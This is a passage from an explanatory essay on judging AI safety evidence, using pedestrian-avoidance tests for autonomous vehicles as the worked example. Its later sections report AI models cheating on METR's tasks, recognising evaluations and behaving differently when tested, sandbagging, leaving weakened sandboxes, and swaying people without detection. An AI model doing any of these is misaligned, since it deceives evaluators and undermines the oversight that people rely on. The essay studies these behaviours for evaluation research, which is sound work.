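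The main score should therefore be the 85% from swaps that ought to change the action. The tester should still report the other swaps separately, because they reveal a different mistake. If H carries the finished decision, every swap makes the vehicle do whatever it did in the source scene. That candidate scores 75% on the 400 swaps, but it also makes the vehicle brake hard on an empty road when the source scene contained an emergency. It fails every swap like the worked example, in which neither original scene involved braking.

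She shouldn't treat the 400 swaps as 400 independent tests, because they reuse the same 40 scenes. If the network handles one base scene oddly, that scene can spoil up to 20 swaps.

A high score doesn't establish what H represents. If the lamp post's shadow appears in every source scene with a pedestrian and in none without one, H might represent "shadow on the road" and give the same results. To distinguish the shadow from the pedestrian, the tester adds source scenes with a shadow and no pedestrian. Under the high-level model, swapping in H from these scenes won't cause braking. If the vehicle brakes, H represents the shadow.

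### Several explanations for one network

More than one high-level model can pass every swap. Méloux and colleagues looked for competing explanations in networks small enough to check exhaustively. In their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations such as AND and OR, so the researchers asked which one the network used and where in the network it was carried out.

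They first tried every way of deleting parts of the network and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They then assigned logical operations to the neurons in each circuit wherever the activations allowed it, and found an average of 536 valid interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

Next, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps with a perfect IIA. They found 159 such matches, at least one for each algorithm, so a perfect score did not show which algorithm the network used or which neurons carried it out.

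The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. The table gives the median for networks in which the search found at least one explanation.

| Search | Two neurons per hidden layer | Five neurons per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit, then interpret it | 38 | 910,000 |
| Choose an algorithm, then locate it | 8 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one valid placement of an algorithm.

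Several explanations can easily fit a toy network equally well. XOR, for example, has only four possible inputs apart from added noise, so there are few chances for two explanations to disagree. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four functions, which suggests that richer tasks help. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked perfectly. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models are very different from their examples, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why it would. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't resolve the problem in their experiments either.

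They also discuss whether it matters that several explanations can fit the same network. On a pragmatic view, an explanation needs to let people predict and control the network, and several may do that equally well. Some of these ambiguities are acceptable in a safety case. "Brake if a pedestrian is in the path and time is short" and "keep driving unless a pedestrian is in the path and time is short" describe the same behaviour in every scene, and both depend on the pedestrian. Ambiguity between an explanation that depends on the pedestrian and one that depends on her shadow is not acceptable, because they predict different results on a cloudy day. Testers don't need to narrow the list to one explanation, but they do need to find scenes or swaps that rule out explanations until all those left predict the same behaviour on the street.

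### When the mapping does the work

Networks often spread a piece of information over many neurons, which may also carry other information. In that case, testers can't swap that piece of information by swapping a few neurons. Instead, they apply an alignment map, a reversible function that re-expresses a layer's activations as a new set of variables. They then swap one of those variables and convert the result back into activations. Most studies use linear maps, such as rotations, on the hypothesis that networks encode information along straight lines in the space of activations.

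Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without that restriction, a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm, under fairly weak assumptions such as different inputs producing different hidden states. A perfect score then gives no information about how the network works.

Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that this can happen in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Language models with random weights can't do this, but the flexible maps still reached an IIA of 100% on these models. On another task, non-linear maps reached more than 80% in randomly initialised networks. The smallest trained models in the Pythia family also couldn't solve the name task, but the researchers could still align them with the algorithm.

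A similar map could match a driving network with random weights to the rule "brake if a pedestrian is in the path and time is short". The match would come from what the map had learned, just as a large probe can memorise arbitrary labels.

Restricting testers to linear maps avoids the trivial result, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly. If a vehicle encodes pedestrians that way, a linear map may miss a detection that the vehicle uses. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow, which is the dilemma in their title. They also found that the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed, so the map's complexity is some evidence of what the network has learned.

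A tester can't resolve the dilemma, but she can keep it from producing a false result. She should choose the type of map before looking at the scores, fit it on one set of scenes, and measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on another. She should also repeat the analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. Suppose the trained network scores 85% on the swaps that should change the action. If the random copy scores 80%, nearly all of the apparent success could come from the map. If the random copy scores 10%, the 85% is much better evidence about the trained network.

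### How far these methods reach

Barez and colleagues, in a survey covering work up to the middle of 2026, consider mechanistic analysis most necessary for claims that behavioural tests can't support, such as that a system lacks a certain capability or will stay safe beyond the inputs in the test. But they caution that the explanations are often incomplete, and that the widespread assumption that understanding a network makes it safer is largely untested. They regard evaluation methods and safety benchmarks as the field's most pressing open problems.

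Most methods for finding circuits in language models explain how a model produces a single token, which is a word or part of a word. Barez and colleagues say it remains hard to explain behaviour that unfolds over many tokens. The swaps described here have a similar limit, because they explain a single braking decision. If a vehicle plans ten times a second and a pedestrian takes three seconds to cross its path, the vehicle makes 30 decisions, each of which changes the next image. A state that controls the first decision may have little effect on whether the vehicle stays stopped until the pedestrian reaches the kerb, so the tester has to repeat the swaps at several points in the crossing.

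Finding a mechanism also doesn't guarantee control over it. An edit that works on one model or task may fail on another. Testers have to repeat the swaps after an update, because a retrained network may represent "pedestrian in path" in different activations.

The swaps support the high-level model only for the kinds of scene tested, so forty scenes from one track give little evidence that it holds on streets. Testers can take more base and source scenes from street recordings, including ones with rain, crowds and children between parked cars.

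## When the system recognises or exploits the test

Recorders, edited reasoning and activation swaps all provide evidence about test runs, and the test itself can cause the pass. The system may have memorised a fixed test, or its developers may have tuned it to that test. It may satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. It may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in use.

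### Memorised and over-tuned tests

Suppose a vehicle fails 30 of the 200 pedestrian crossings in a developer's simulator. Engineers fix the faults and rerun the same crossings until the vehicle passes all 200. The 3/n rule, which would put the failure rate below 1.5%, doesn't apply to these passes because the engineers kept changing the vehicle until it achieved them. If the vehicle then fails 18 of 200 new crossings from the same generator, its real failure rate is probably nearer 9%.

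Koopman, Kane and Black, in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019), relate this to the "pesticide paradox", which the software tester Boris Beizer described in 1990. A pesticide leaves behind the insects that resist it. Similarly, a system that engineers have debugged against a fixed suite is free only of the bugs that the suite can find. A very slightly different scene may be enough to trigger the remaining bugs.

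Fixing more bugs may not help much. Suppose a vehicle has 10,000 rare bugs, each of which causes a failure once in 10 million miles. Together they cause one failure every 1,000 miles. After engineers fix 500 of them, the vehicle still fails about every 1,050 miles. Koopman and colleagues add that a fix can introduce a new bug.

Testers usually guard against this by keeping some crossings away from the engineers and using them only for the final check. The 18 failures are informative because nobody had tuned the vehicle to those crossings. Once the engineers have seen the crossings and fixed the failures, the testers need a new set.

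Language models can memorise a test more directly, because they learn from huge collections of text that may include its questions and answers. Researchers call this test-set contamination. Anthropic disclosed a case in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, its report on how it tested the model. The training data included the public test set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles. Anthropic reported scores from a semi-private set that it had not trained on, so the contamination doesn't by itself invalidate them.

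A system that passes a test with the help of leaked answers may also be able to pass without them. Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, after discovering leaked or unintended solutions. When Anthropic reran 11 affected questions without the leaks, the model still got 8 right. The original passes on those 8 questions were worthless as evidence of this ability because the model could have used the leaks.

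### Passing the scorer without doing the task

A vehicle can satisfy a badly written test oracle without encountering the pedestrian. Suppose developers train a planner in simulation and reward it whenever the gap to the pedestrian stays above one metre. A planner that parks at the start of the track passes every run. The developers can add a rule that the vehicle must reach the far end within two minutes, but the planner may then find another way to satisfy the rules. A vehicle that brakes for a shadow, by contrast, does at least avoid the pedestrian.

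In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that this problem made one of its main measurements, the 50% time horizon, unusable for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

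METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate therefore depended mostly on how METR scored those attempts:

| Scoring of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
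| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The way testers score cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at long tasks, solving 4 honestly, failing 6 and cheating on 10. The same behaviour gives a success rate of 20% if testers count cheating as failure, 40% if they drop those attempts, and 70% if they count cheating as success.

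Each rule also measures something different. Counting cheating as failure estimates how often the model does the task as asked, which matters to somebody who wants the work done. It can underestimate the model's ability, because the model may have cheated on tasks it could have solved. That is a problem if a safety case depends on the model lacking some ability. Dropping the attempts would be fair only if the model cheated on a random selection of tasks. In Sol's case, dropping them left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval. Counting cheating as success mixes skill at the task with skill at beating the test.

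Even the strict figure counts any cheating that METR did not detect as a success. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. A tester who had recorded only passes would have reported over 270 hours and had no reason to doubt that figure.

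METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of Sol. METR was also somewhat reassured by how overt the misbehaviour was, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice more serious problems too. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, because the models might have learned to evade detection.

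### Volkswagen's emissions software

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in Volkswagen diesel cars detected official emissions tests from signals such as the steering wheel's position, the speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the emission controls fully on during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million vehicles worldwide had such software.

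Volkswagen's diesel cars would have passed further laboratory tests too. Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem in 2014 by measuring emissions with portable instruments while driving on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The measurements showed that the cars behaved differently on the road, but not why. Regulators questioned the company for more than a year before it admitted that the cars' software detected laboratory tests and lowered emissions during them.

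Volkswagen's engineers wrote the rule that recognised the test, so investigators could look for it in the code. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone writing such a rule. Its training text includes descriptions of AI tests, and further training may reward it for behaving well in situations that resemble them.

A driving network could learn to drive cautiously wherever there is a test rig and no other traffic, even if it has no concept of a test. To catch this, the tester has to move the crossing test to a setting the vehicle can't distinguish from a street.

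### Recognition that the model doesn't mention

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models, when asked, could tell test transcripts from transcripts of ordinary use significantly better than chance. That September, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that mentions of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run.

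Testers usually measure awareness by having another model search the reasoning for such mentions. The count misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down, just as a chain of thought can omit other causes of an answer. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a striking example from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. It compared two versions of Claude:

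| Measure | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

A tester who saw only the second row would conclude that the newer model recognised tests less often. But asking the model afterwards can also mislead, because the question may prompt a suspicion that the model didn't have during the task.

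Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared what six open-weight models wrote with what their activations contained in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. At its best layer in each model, the probe ranked a test prompt as more test-like than an ordinary one more than 70% of the time. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts gave no sign that the model was aware of being tested. The probe's score for a prompt was also a poor predictor of whether the model would mention a test.

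The probe's success doesn't establish that the models recognised the tests. The test prompts came from a benchmark for honesty and the ordinary ones from real conversations, so they also differed in subject and style, which the probe could have detected instead. To check a probe properly, a tester needs to know whether the model took each prompt for a test.

Donnelly and colleagues tried to create that label. They trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. The sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a set of exam questions, although the reasoning mentioned a test question in only 17%. It appeared in 5.0% of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and in 94.3% when the instructions said the conversation was an evaluation.

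The researchers then tried three kinds of tool for reading activations, including ten probes, without giving the tools any information about what the sign meant. None reliably predicted when the sign would appear. When the model wasn't told about the evaluation, it responded mostly to obvious cues that it was in an exam, so its awareness should have been fairly easy to detect. The tools might do better on a model that hadn't been trained to hide its awareness, but their failure is a good reason not to treat a probe that detects no awareness as proof that the model has none.

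### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. Let r be the share of tests that a model recognises, a its rate of misbehaviour when it believes it is being tested, and b the rate when it doesn't. Testers then measure

r × a + (1 − r) × b

Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests, and misbehaves 0.1% of the time when it suspects a test and 5% when it doesn't. Testers would measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%. If the model wrongly suspects a test in 10% of ordinary use, its rate there is 0.1 × 0.1% + 0.9 × 5% = 4.51%, nearly eight times as high. Another model might also recognise 90% of tests but misbehave 0.59% of the time whether it suspects a test or not. The two models would have the same test result and the same recognition rate, so testers also need to know how much each model's misbehaviour rate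 changes when it suspects a test.

The evidence on that difference is mixed. According to Donnelly and colleagues, Apollo and OpenAI found that adding or removing thoughts about evaluation in a model's reasoning changed how often it took covert actions. But Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are abilities that vary independently.

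A system can also recognise a test and still act for a good reason. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a conversation in which a user asked for help with a darknet marketplace. The model's activations suggested that it took the request for a safety test, but it refused on what the summary calls genuine ethical grounds. This is another case in which either of two causes could have produced the result alone. The model might also have refused a real criminal, but this conversation alone can't show that.

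Heidari and colleagues recount that an outside evaluator faced with this uncertainty declined to issue an assessment of one Claude model because the model mentioned being evaluated so often that the results were unreliable. This was reasonable for an evaluator who could see only behaviour. A developer with access to the activations can try to measure b directly.

### Suppressing the recognition

Anthropic has done this since Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The method is a form of activation steering, and in outline it works like this:

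1. Write pairs of texts that differ in whether they present a situation as real or as a test.
2. Run the model on both and average the differences between their activations. The result is a direction, v, that should represent "this is a test".
3. Run the safety tests again, replacing the activations h with h − λv as the model writes. The number λ sets the strength of the push.
4. Compare how often the model misbehaves with and without the push.

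For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers also used internal features related to evaluation, which they found with a tool that separates activations into more interpretable parts. Hua reports in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that steering made the model mention tests less often and sometimes made it misbehave more. According to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, its misalignment rate was 0% before suppression and 8% afterwards. These figures suggest that the 0% was a poor estimate of how the model would behave if it didn't suspect a test, but they don't establish the essay's claim that the model was faking good behaviour to get past the audit.

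In later results, the effect of suppressing test recognition depended on the type of misbehaviour. Mythos Preview appeared to recognise tests without saying so in about 29% of transcripts. Suppressing this recognition made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. In Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic found a slightly larger effect on deception than in earlier models but still called it modest.

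Steering can also damage the model. Heidari and colleagues found that strong steering sometimes made Qwen3-32B return empty answers. Weaker damage would be harder to notice, and a slightly damaged model may agree to a harmful request for reasons unrelated to its beliefs about testing. The tester can check for this by repeating the experiment with a random direction, as when erasing what a probe found.

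A random direction doesn't control for a second meaning that v may carry. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that steering the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b with features related to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features related to scheming. Steering against "this is a test" might therefore also change how much a model tries to please. It might have made Mythos Preview less suspicious of users in general, which could explain why the model cooperated more with misuse but deceived hardly more. To check, the tester could compare v with directions for suspicion and sycophancy, and see whether suppressing those has the same effect.

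Incomplete suppression causes the opposite error, an underestimate. If the push lowers recognition from 90% to 50% in the invented model above, the testers measure 2.55%, about half of the 5% they are trying to measure. The model may still recognise tests after it stops mentioning them, so checking for mentions can't confirm that the push worked.

Outside researchers have mostly studied steering on models whose weights they can download. In the most direct check, Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints (optional notes in Python code) during evaluations but not in ordinary use, so they knew how it should behave once it no longer believed it was being tested. Steering it towards ordinary use reduced the type hints. This is good evidence that the method can work, though adding type hints on cue is a much simpler habit than behaving well for an examiner.

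Heidari and colleagues' experiment supports a narrower claim. Pushing towards "this is a test" made the models mention evaluation more, which shows that the direction influences what they write. Pushing the other way couldn't reduce mentions much because they were already rare. Heidari and colleagues didn't measure whether the models then behaved worse, so the study doesn't replicate Anthropic's result. Abdelnabi and Salem did measure safety-relevant behaviour, and found that the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models, so a developer can't assume that a result for one model holds for another.

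### The latest Claude models

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. In the model's behavioural audits, an investigator with tools for reading activations examines each transcript, and a judge scores the model's evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the awareness appears to have shaped a concrete choice. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares these scores across recent models.

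Anthropic also ran more than 1,800 tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to confine a model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share in which each model used something outside it. These are the models with both figures:

| Model | Audit transcripts scored 6 or more for awareness | Sandbox tests in which the model went outside |
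|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 stayed inside the sandbox far more often than Mythos 5.1 and was also more aware of being tested. It might have become more obedient, or better at noticing that a weak sandbox was a test. The figures for Opus 5.5 are some evidence against the second explanation, because it was about as aware as Mythos 5.1 but left the sandbox less than a sixth as often. A large improvement is therefore possible without a large rise in awareness. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two columns come from different tests and a model may recognise one kind more easily than the other.

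A score of 6 also doesn't show in which direction the awareness affected the model's behaviour. The model might have refused something it would otherwise have done, or gone further because it believed nothing real was at stake. According to cheema, Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of that effect. Running the sandbox tests with recognition suppressed, and again with a random perturbation of the same strength, would help show how much of the fall from 21% to 3.1% depends on the model suspecting a test.

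## Deciding how much a pass may count

A developer with test results, recordings and experiments on the network still needs a reviewer to decide which claims this evidence supports. For each claim in the safety case, the reviewer can ask whether the evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to Google DeepMind's argument that one of its language models was incapable of a certain kind of harm. By that standard, ten passes beside the lamp post don't support the claim that the system relied on detection rather than on the shadow.

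| Rival explanation | Evidence against it | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | A long series of independent passes | Every explanation that produces a pass each time |
| Irrelevant cue | Passes without the cue, and no braking for the cue alone | Cues nobody listed, and cues that can replace each other |
| Memorised test | Passes on crossings that neither the engineers nor the training data included | Anything the old and new crossings have in common |
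| Exploited scorer | A person watches the recorded passes and confirms that the vehicle did the task | Exploits that the person doesn't recognise |
| Recognised test | The same behaviour when the test looks like ordinary use, or when testers suppress the recognition | Recognition that survives, and side effects of suppressing it |

The real cause might not be in the table, so even after ruling out all five causes listed there, the reviewer needs direct evidence that changing the detection changes what the vehicle does.

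### A verdict on the pedestrian campaign

Suppose a developer claims that its vehicle avoids pedestrians on city streets in daylight because it detects them. It submits these results, which are invented:

- The 40 crossings described earlier, all with an adult-sized dummy and none of them seen by the engineers beforehand. The vehicle passed every one, and the six without a timely pedestrian track were among the ten runs in low sun.
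- It stopped in 20 further crossings without the lamp post's shadow. It drove on in 20 runs with the shadow and the moving rig but no dummy.
- Testers replayed the 30 runs outside low sun in a simulator. When they deleted the detection, the vehicle never braked. When they inserted it on an empty road, the vehicle always braked.

The reviewer can't accept the claim as worded, but can accept part of it.

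| Claim | Verdict | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| On this track, outside low sun, the vehicle avoids an adult dummy because it detects it | Supported | New crossings to confirm that low sun was the only problem |
| It does the same in low sun | Not supported (tracked in 4 of 10 runs) | A new series in low sun, with the camera frames saved |
| It does the same for children and wheelchair users | Untested | Dummies of other sizes and shapes |
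| It does the same on city streets | Not yet supported | Street recordings, then staged crossings on a closed street |

The developer noticed the low-sun pattern only after the runs, so the count of 30 successes out of 30 is biased in the system's favor. Even without that bias, the 95% interval used earlier includes detection rates as low as 88.4%, which is far too low for a street.

Because the accepted claim names a cause, the developer can now test its two halves separately. Suppose the perception software detects all 3,000 pedestrians in a set of street recordings early enough, and the planner avoids all 3,000 simulated pedestrians whose detections it receives. By the 3/n rule, each component fails less than 0.1% of the time. The vehicle hits someone only if at least one component fails, so the combined rate is below 0.2%, with at least 90% confidence because each bound has a 5% chance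 of being wrong. About 1,150 live crossings without a failure would give the same bound, but they would all take place on the track, whereas the recordings come from streets.

One pedestrian in 500 is still far too many, but the developer can add recordings and simulated crossings much faster than live crossings. The recordings have to represent the streets the vehicle will use, someone has to mark the pedestrians in them independently, and the simulated detections need realistic errors in position and timing.

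In the meantime, the developer could prevent the vehicle from driving towards a low sun, since the vehicle can calculate the sun's height and direction from the time, its position and its heading. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) recommends phased deployment, in which developers start under restricted conditions and relax the restrictions in stages. Good results from the low-sun series would justify lifting this restriction.

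### After a software update

The verdict applies to one version of the software. After an update, the reviewer has to work out which evidence depended on the part that changed.

| What changed | What testers repeat |
|---|---|
| Perception network | Street recordings, runs with and without suspected cues, and the low-sun series |
| Prediction or planning | Simulated crossings, and the runs in which testers delete or insert the detection |
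| Camera model or position | All perception tests, with images from the new camera |
| A single network that does the whole task | Everything |

A retrained perception network needs new tests of the shadow and the rig, even if it scores higher than the old version, because networks trained the same way except for the random seed can rely on different features.

Any update also needs some live crossing tests, because two parts can each pass their own tests but fail when combined. If new perception software reports pedestrians 0.3 seconds later, a vehicle travelling at 14 metres per second will be 4.2 metres closer to them when its planner can first react. At least some of the crossings should be new to the engineers.

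Barrett and colleagues recommend that a safety case state in advance which changes trigger a new evaluation, how operating data will feed back into the case, and which measurable conditions would invalidate it. DeepMind had said its case covered "immediate successors" to the model within four months. The reviewers considered that too informal, partly because developers spend those months improving abilities, such as planning, that the case assumes are limited.

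### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro addresses scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer didn't intend. DeepMind argues that a model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which includes knowing and using facts about its own deployment. It uses the results of five stealth tests and eleven situational-awareness tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

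In some tests, failure is the reassuring result, but a model can fail even if it has the capability being tested. It might have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. It might have lacked some other skill that the task required, or it might have succeeded if given better tools or instructions.

The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the project for three months. They first read the case separately, to avoid influencing one another. They then examined its scope and logic, worked out ways the model could cause harm, and listed "defeaters", or reasons the argument might fail. They also weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-arguments.

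The reviewers considered rating the strength of the evidence numerically, as in the constructed example with detection, cue and luck, but decided against publishing any numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. For example, nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests checked whether the model would realise that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task. The reviewers used verbal ratings instead. They found moderate support for the claim that the model doesn't reliably show the measured abilities in these tests, and only weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities that matter in use.

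Barrett and colleagues' main objection is that DeepMind, which relied almost entirely on behavioural tests, never argued that these tests are sufficient for such a claim. They write that engineers in established safety-critical industries combine testing with other evidence, such as formal analysis, operating experience and independent assessment. They also say that engineers typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems capable of severe harm. By the 3/n rule, that would take about three billion independent passes.

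The reviewers also questioned the theory behind the tests. They pointed to a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 without any stealth. This is a good objection to the case's top-level claim that the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim about scheming, because the update was an accident.

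DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers report no reply. In its paper, DeepMind had acknowledged that sandbagging or awareness of the tests could distort the results, and that the tests might be too hard or too specific, but it still expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers answer that a developer who leaves such doubts unresolved has to estimate the remaining risk and justify accepting it.

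That standard suits a decision to deploy a model, and the reviewers couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used the case to make such a decision or published it as research. Bloomfield also helped develop the review method, Assurance 2.0, and co-wrote the work the review cites on the limits of black-box testing. Neither point rebuts the objection that the case lacks an argument for relying on behavioural tests.

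### What standards and regulators require

UL 4600 is a US standard for assessing the safety cases of autonomous vehicles. Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* is an unofficial guide by one of the standard's principal contributors, last updated in 2021. The guide describes a safety case as an explanation of "how and why an autonomous vehicle is safe". The standard requires an independent assessor, who may work for the developer. The assessor mainly checks whether the case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team assess its technical substance.

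Under UL 4600, the developer chooses the technology, the design and the form of the safety case. Nothing in the guide suggests that a developer must show why the vehicle passed each test. A credible argument that depends on detection would need that evidence, but one that relies on years of representative driving might not. Outsiders may not be able to tell which kind of argument they are trusting, because the assessment report states how far the safety case conforms to the standard but not what the case contains.

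A related standard, ISO 5083, covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) reports that the standard defines the safety case as proof of acceptable safety for specific features and environments, and that it emphasises monitoring after release. That definition would favour the narrow claims in the worked verdict over a general claim about pedestrians.

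In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must record safety-relevant data, monitor their vehicles after release and show that their test environments are credible. They must also submit a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. One of the new instruments, UN Regulation No. 185, isn't in force yet. According to a United Nations notice dated 30 July 2026, it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object within six months.

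Japan's representative explained that the drafters chose to rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report reproduced in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. This leaves room for evidence about causes, but the published descriptions mention no general duty to supply it. In October 2026, Japan proposed that regulators discuss driving systems built from a single AI model. The GlobalAutoRegs summary lists concerns that it is hard to see how these systems make decisions, reproduce their behavior, and find the cause of an accident. Requirements specific to such systems are only a possibility for discussion in the proposal, so the question of legibility is still open.

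Regulators haven't settled how to handle updates. The Netherlands has proposed regulating AI in vehicles through the manufacturer's internal processes, including its control of changes, so that model updates would not need new approval. Regulators would not have to review every monthly release, but the manufacturer would decide which tests an update makes obsolete.

### Giving a simpler monitor the last word

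Developers can also design the vehicle so that its safety depends less on why the opaque part succeeds. Koopman and Wagner suggest separating the most complex functions from simpler safety functions, and the US Department of Defense recommends a similar approach, runtime assurance. In the pedestrian example, a learned planner proposes a path, and a short program called the monitor checks it and can override it.

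Suppose the monitor brakes fully whenever an obstacle in the planned path is closer than

d = vt + v²/2a + m

where v is the vehicle's speed, t the response time, a the braking deceleration and m a safety margin. With the speed, response time and braking from the earlier stopping-distance example, and a margin of 2 metres, d is 23 metres. A reviewer can read this rule and check it line by line. Testers can also replace the planner's output with a command to drive straight at the dummy, and see whether the monitor stops the vehicle. They don't have to wait for the planner to fail by itself.

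A planner that relies on a lamp post's shadow is much less dangerous if the monitor works, because the monitor still brakes on a street that has no lamp post. The recorder then has to log which component braked, or the developer may credit the planner with passes that the monitor produced.

But the monitor must also detect the pedestrian. If it uses the same object list as the planner, both will miss a person who isn't on that list. The developer can then check the braking rule, but the system still depends on opaque perception as much as before.

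A developer can reply that the monitor has an easier task. It only has to detect whether something solid is in the path, which a separate radar or laser scanner may be able to do without classifying the object. The pedestrian's jacket wouldn't affect a monitor that uses such a sensor. But because it doesn't classify objects, the monitor may brake hard for a plastic bag or a cloud of steam, and the car behind may hit the vehicle. It also can't predict that someone standing at the kerb is about to step out.

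A second sensor helps most if it fails at different times from the first. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of pedestrians. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters. But suppose all the misses happen in heavy rain, which accounts for 5% of encounters, and each sensor independently misses 20% of pedestrians in that rain. Each still misses 1% overall, but both miss the same pedestrian once in 500 encounters, twenty times as often.

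Software can share weaknesses too. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that predict the consequences of actions. It warns that shared representations and data can make the parts of an integrated system fail together, and says that a model is useful as an evaluator only if it is sufficiently independent of the system it evaluates. A learned monitor trained on the same street images as the planner would lack some of that independence.

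Neither sensor can detect a child behind a parked van. A vehicle with the same braking and response time can stop within 10 metres only at speeds up to about 8.8 metres per second, or 32 kilometres per hour. The monitor could enforce that limit beside parked vehicles. It would then have to detect the van, which is much easier than detecting the child, and the safety case would have to show that the monitor does so reliably.

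DeepMind's case relies on people as monitors and assumes that they will oversee the model about as closely as they oversee employees. Barrett and colleagues object that the case doesn't specify who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or how they could shut the model down. In one of DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection. An overseer who gets most of her information from the model has the same weakness as a monitor that reads the planner's object list.

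### Whether explainable AI is necessary

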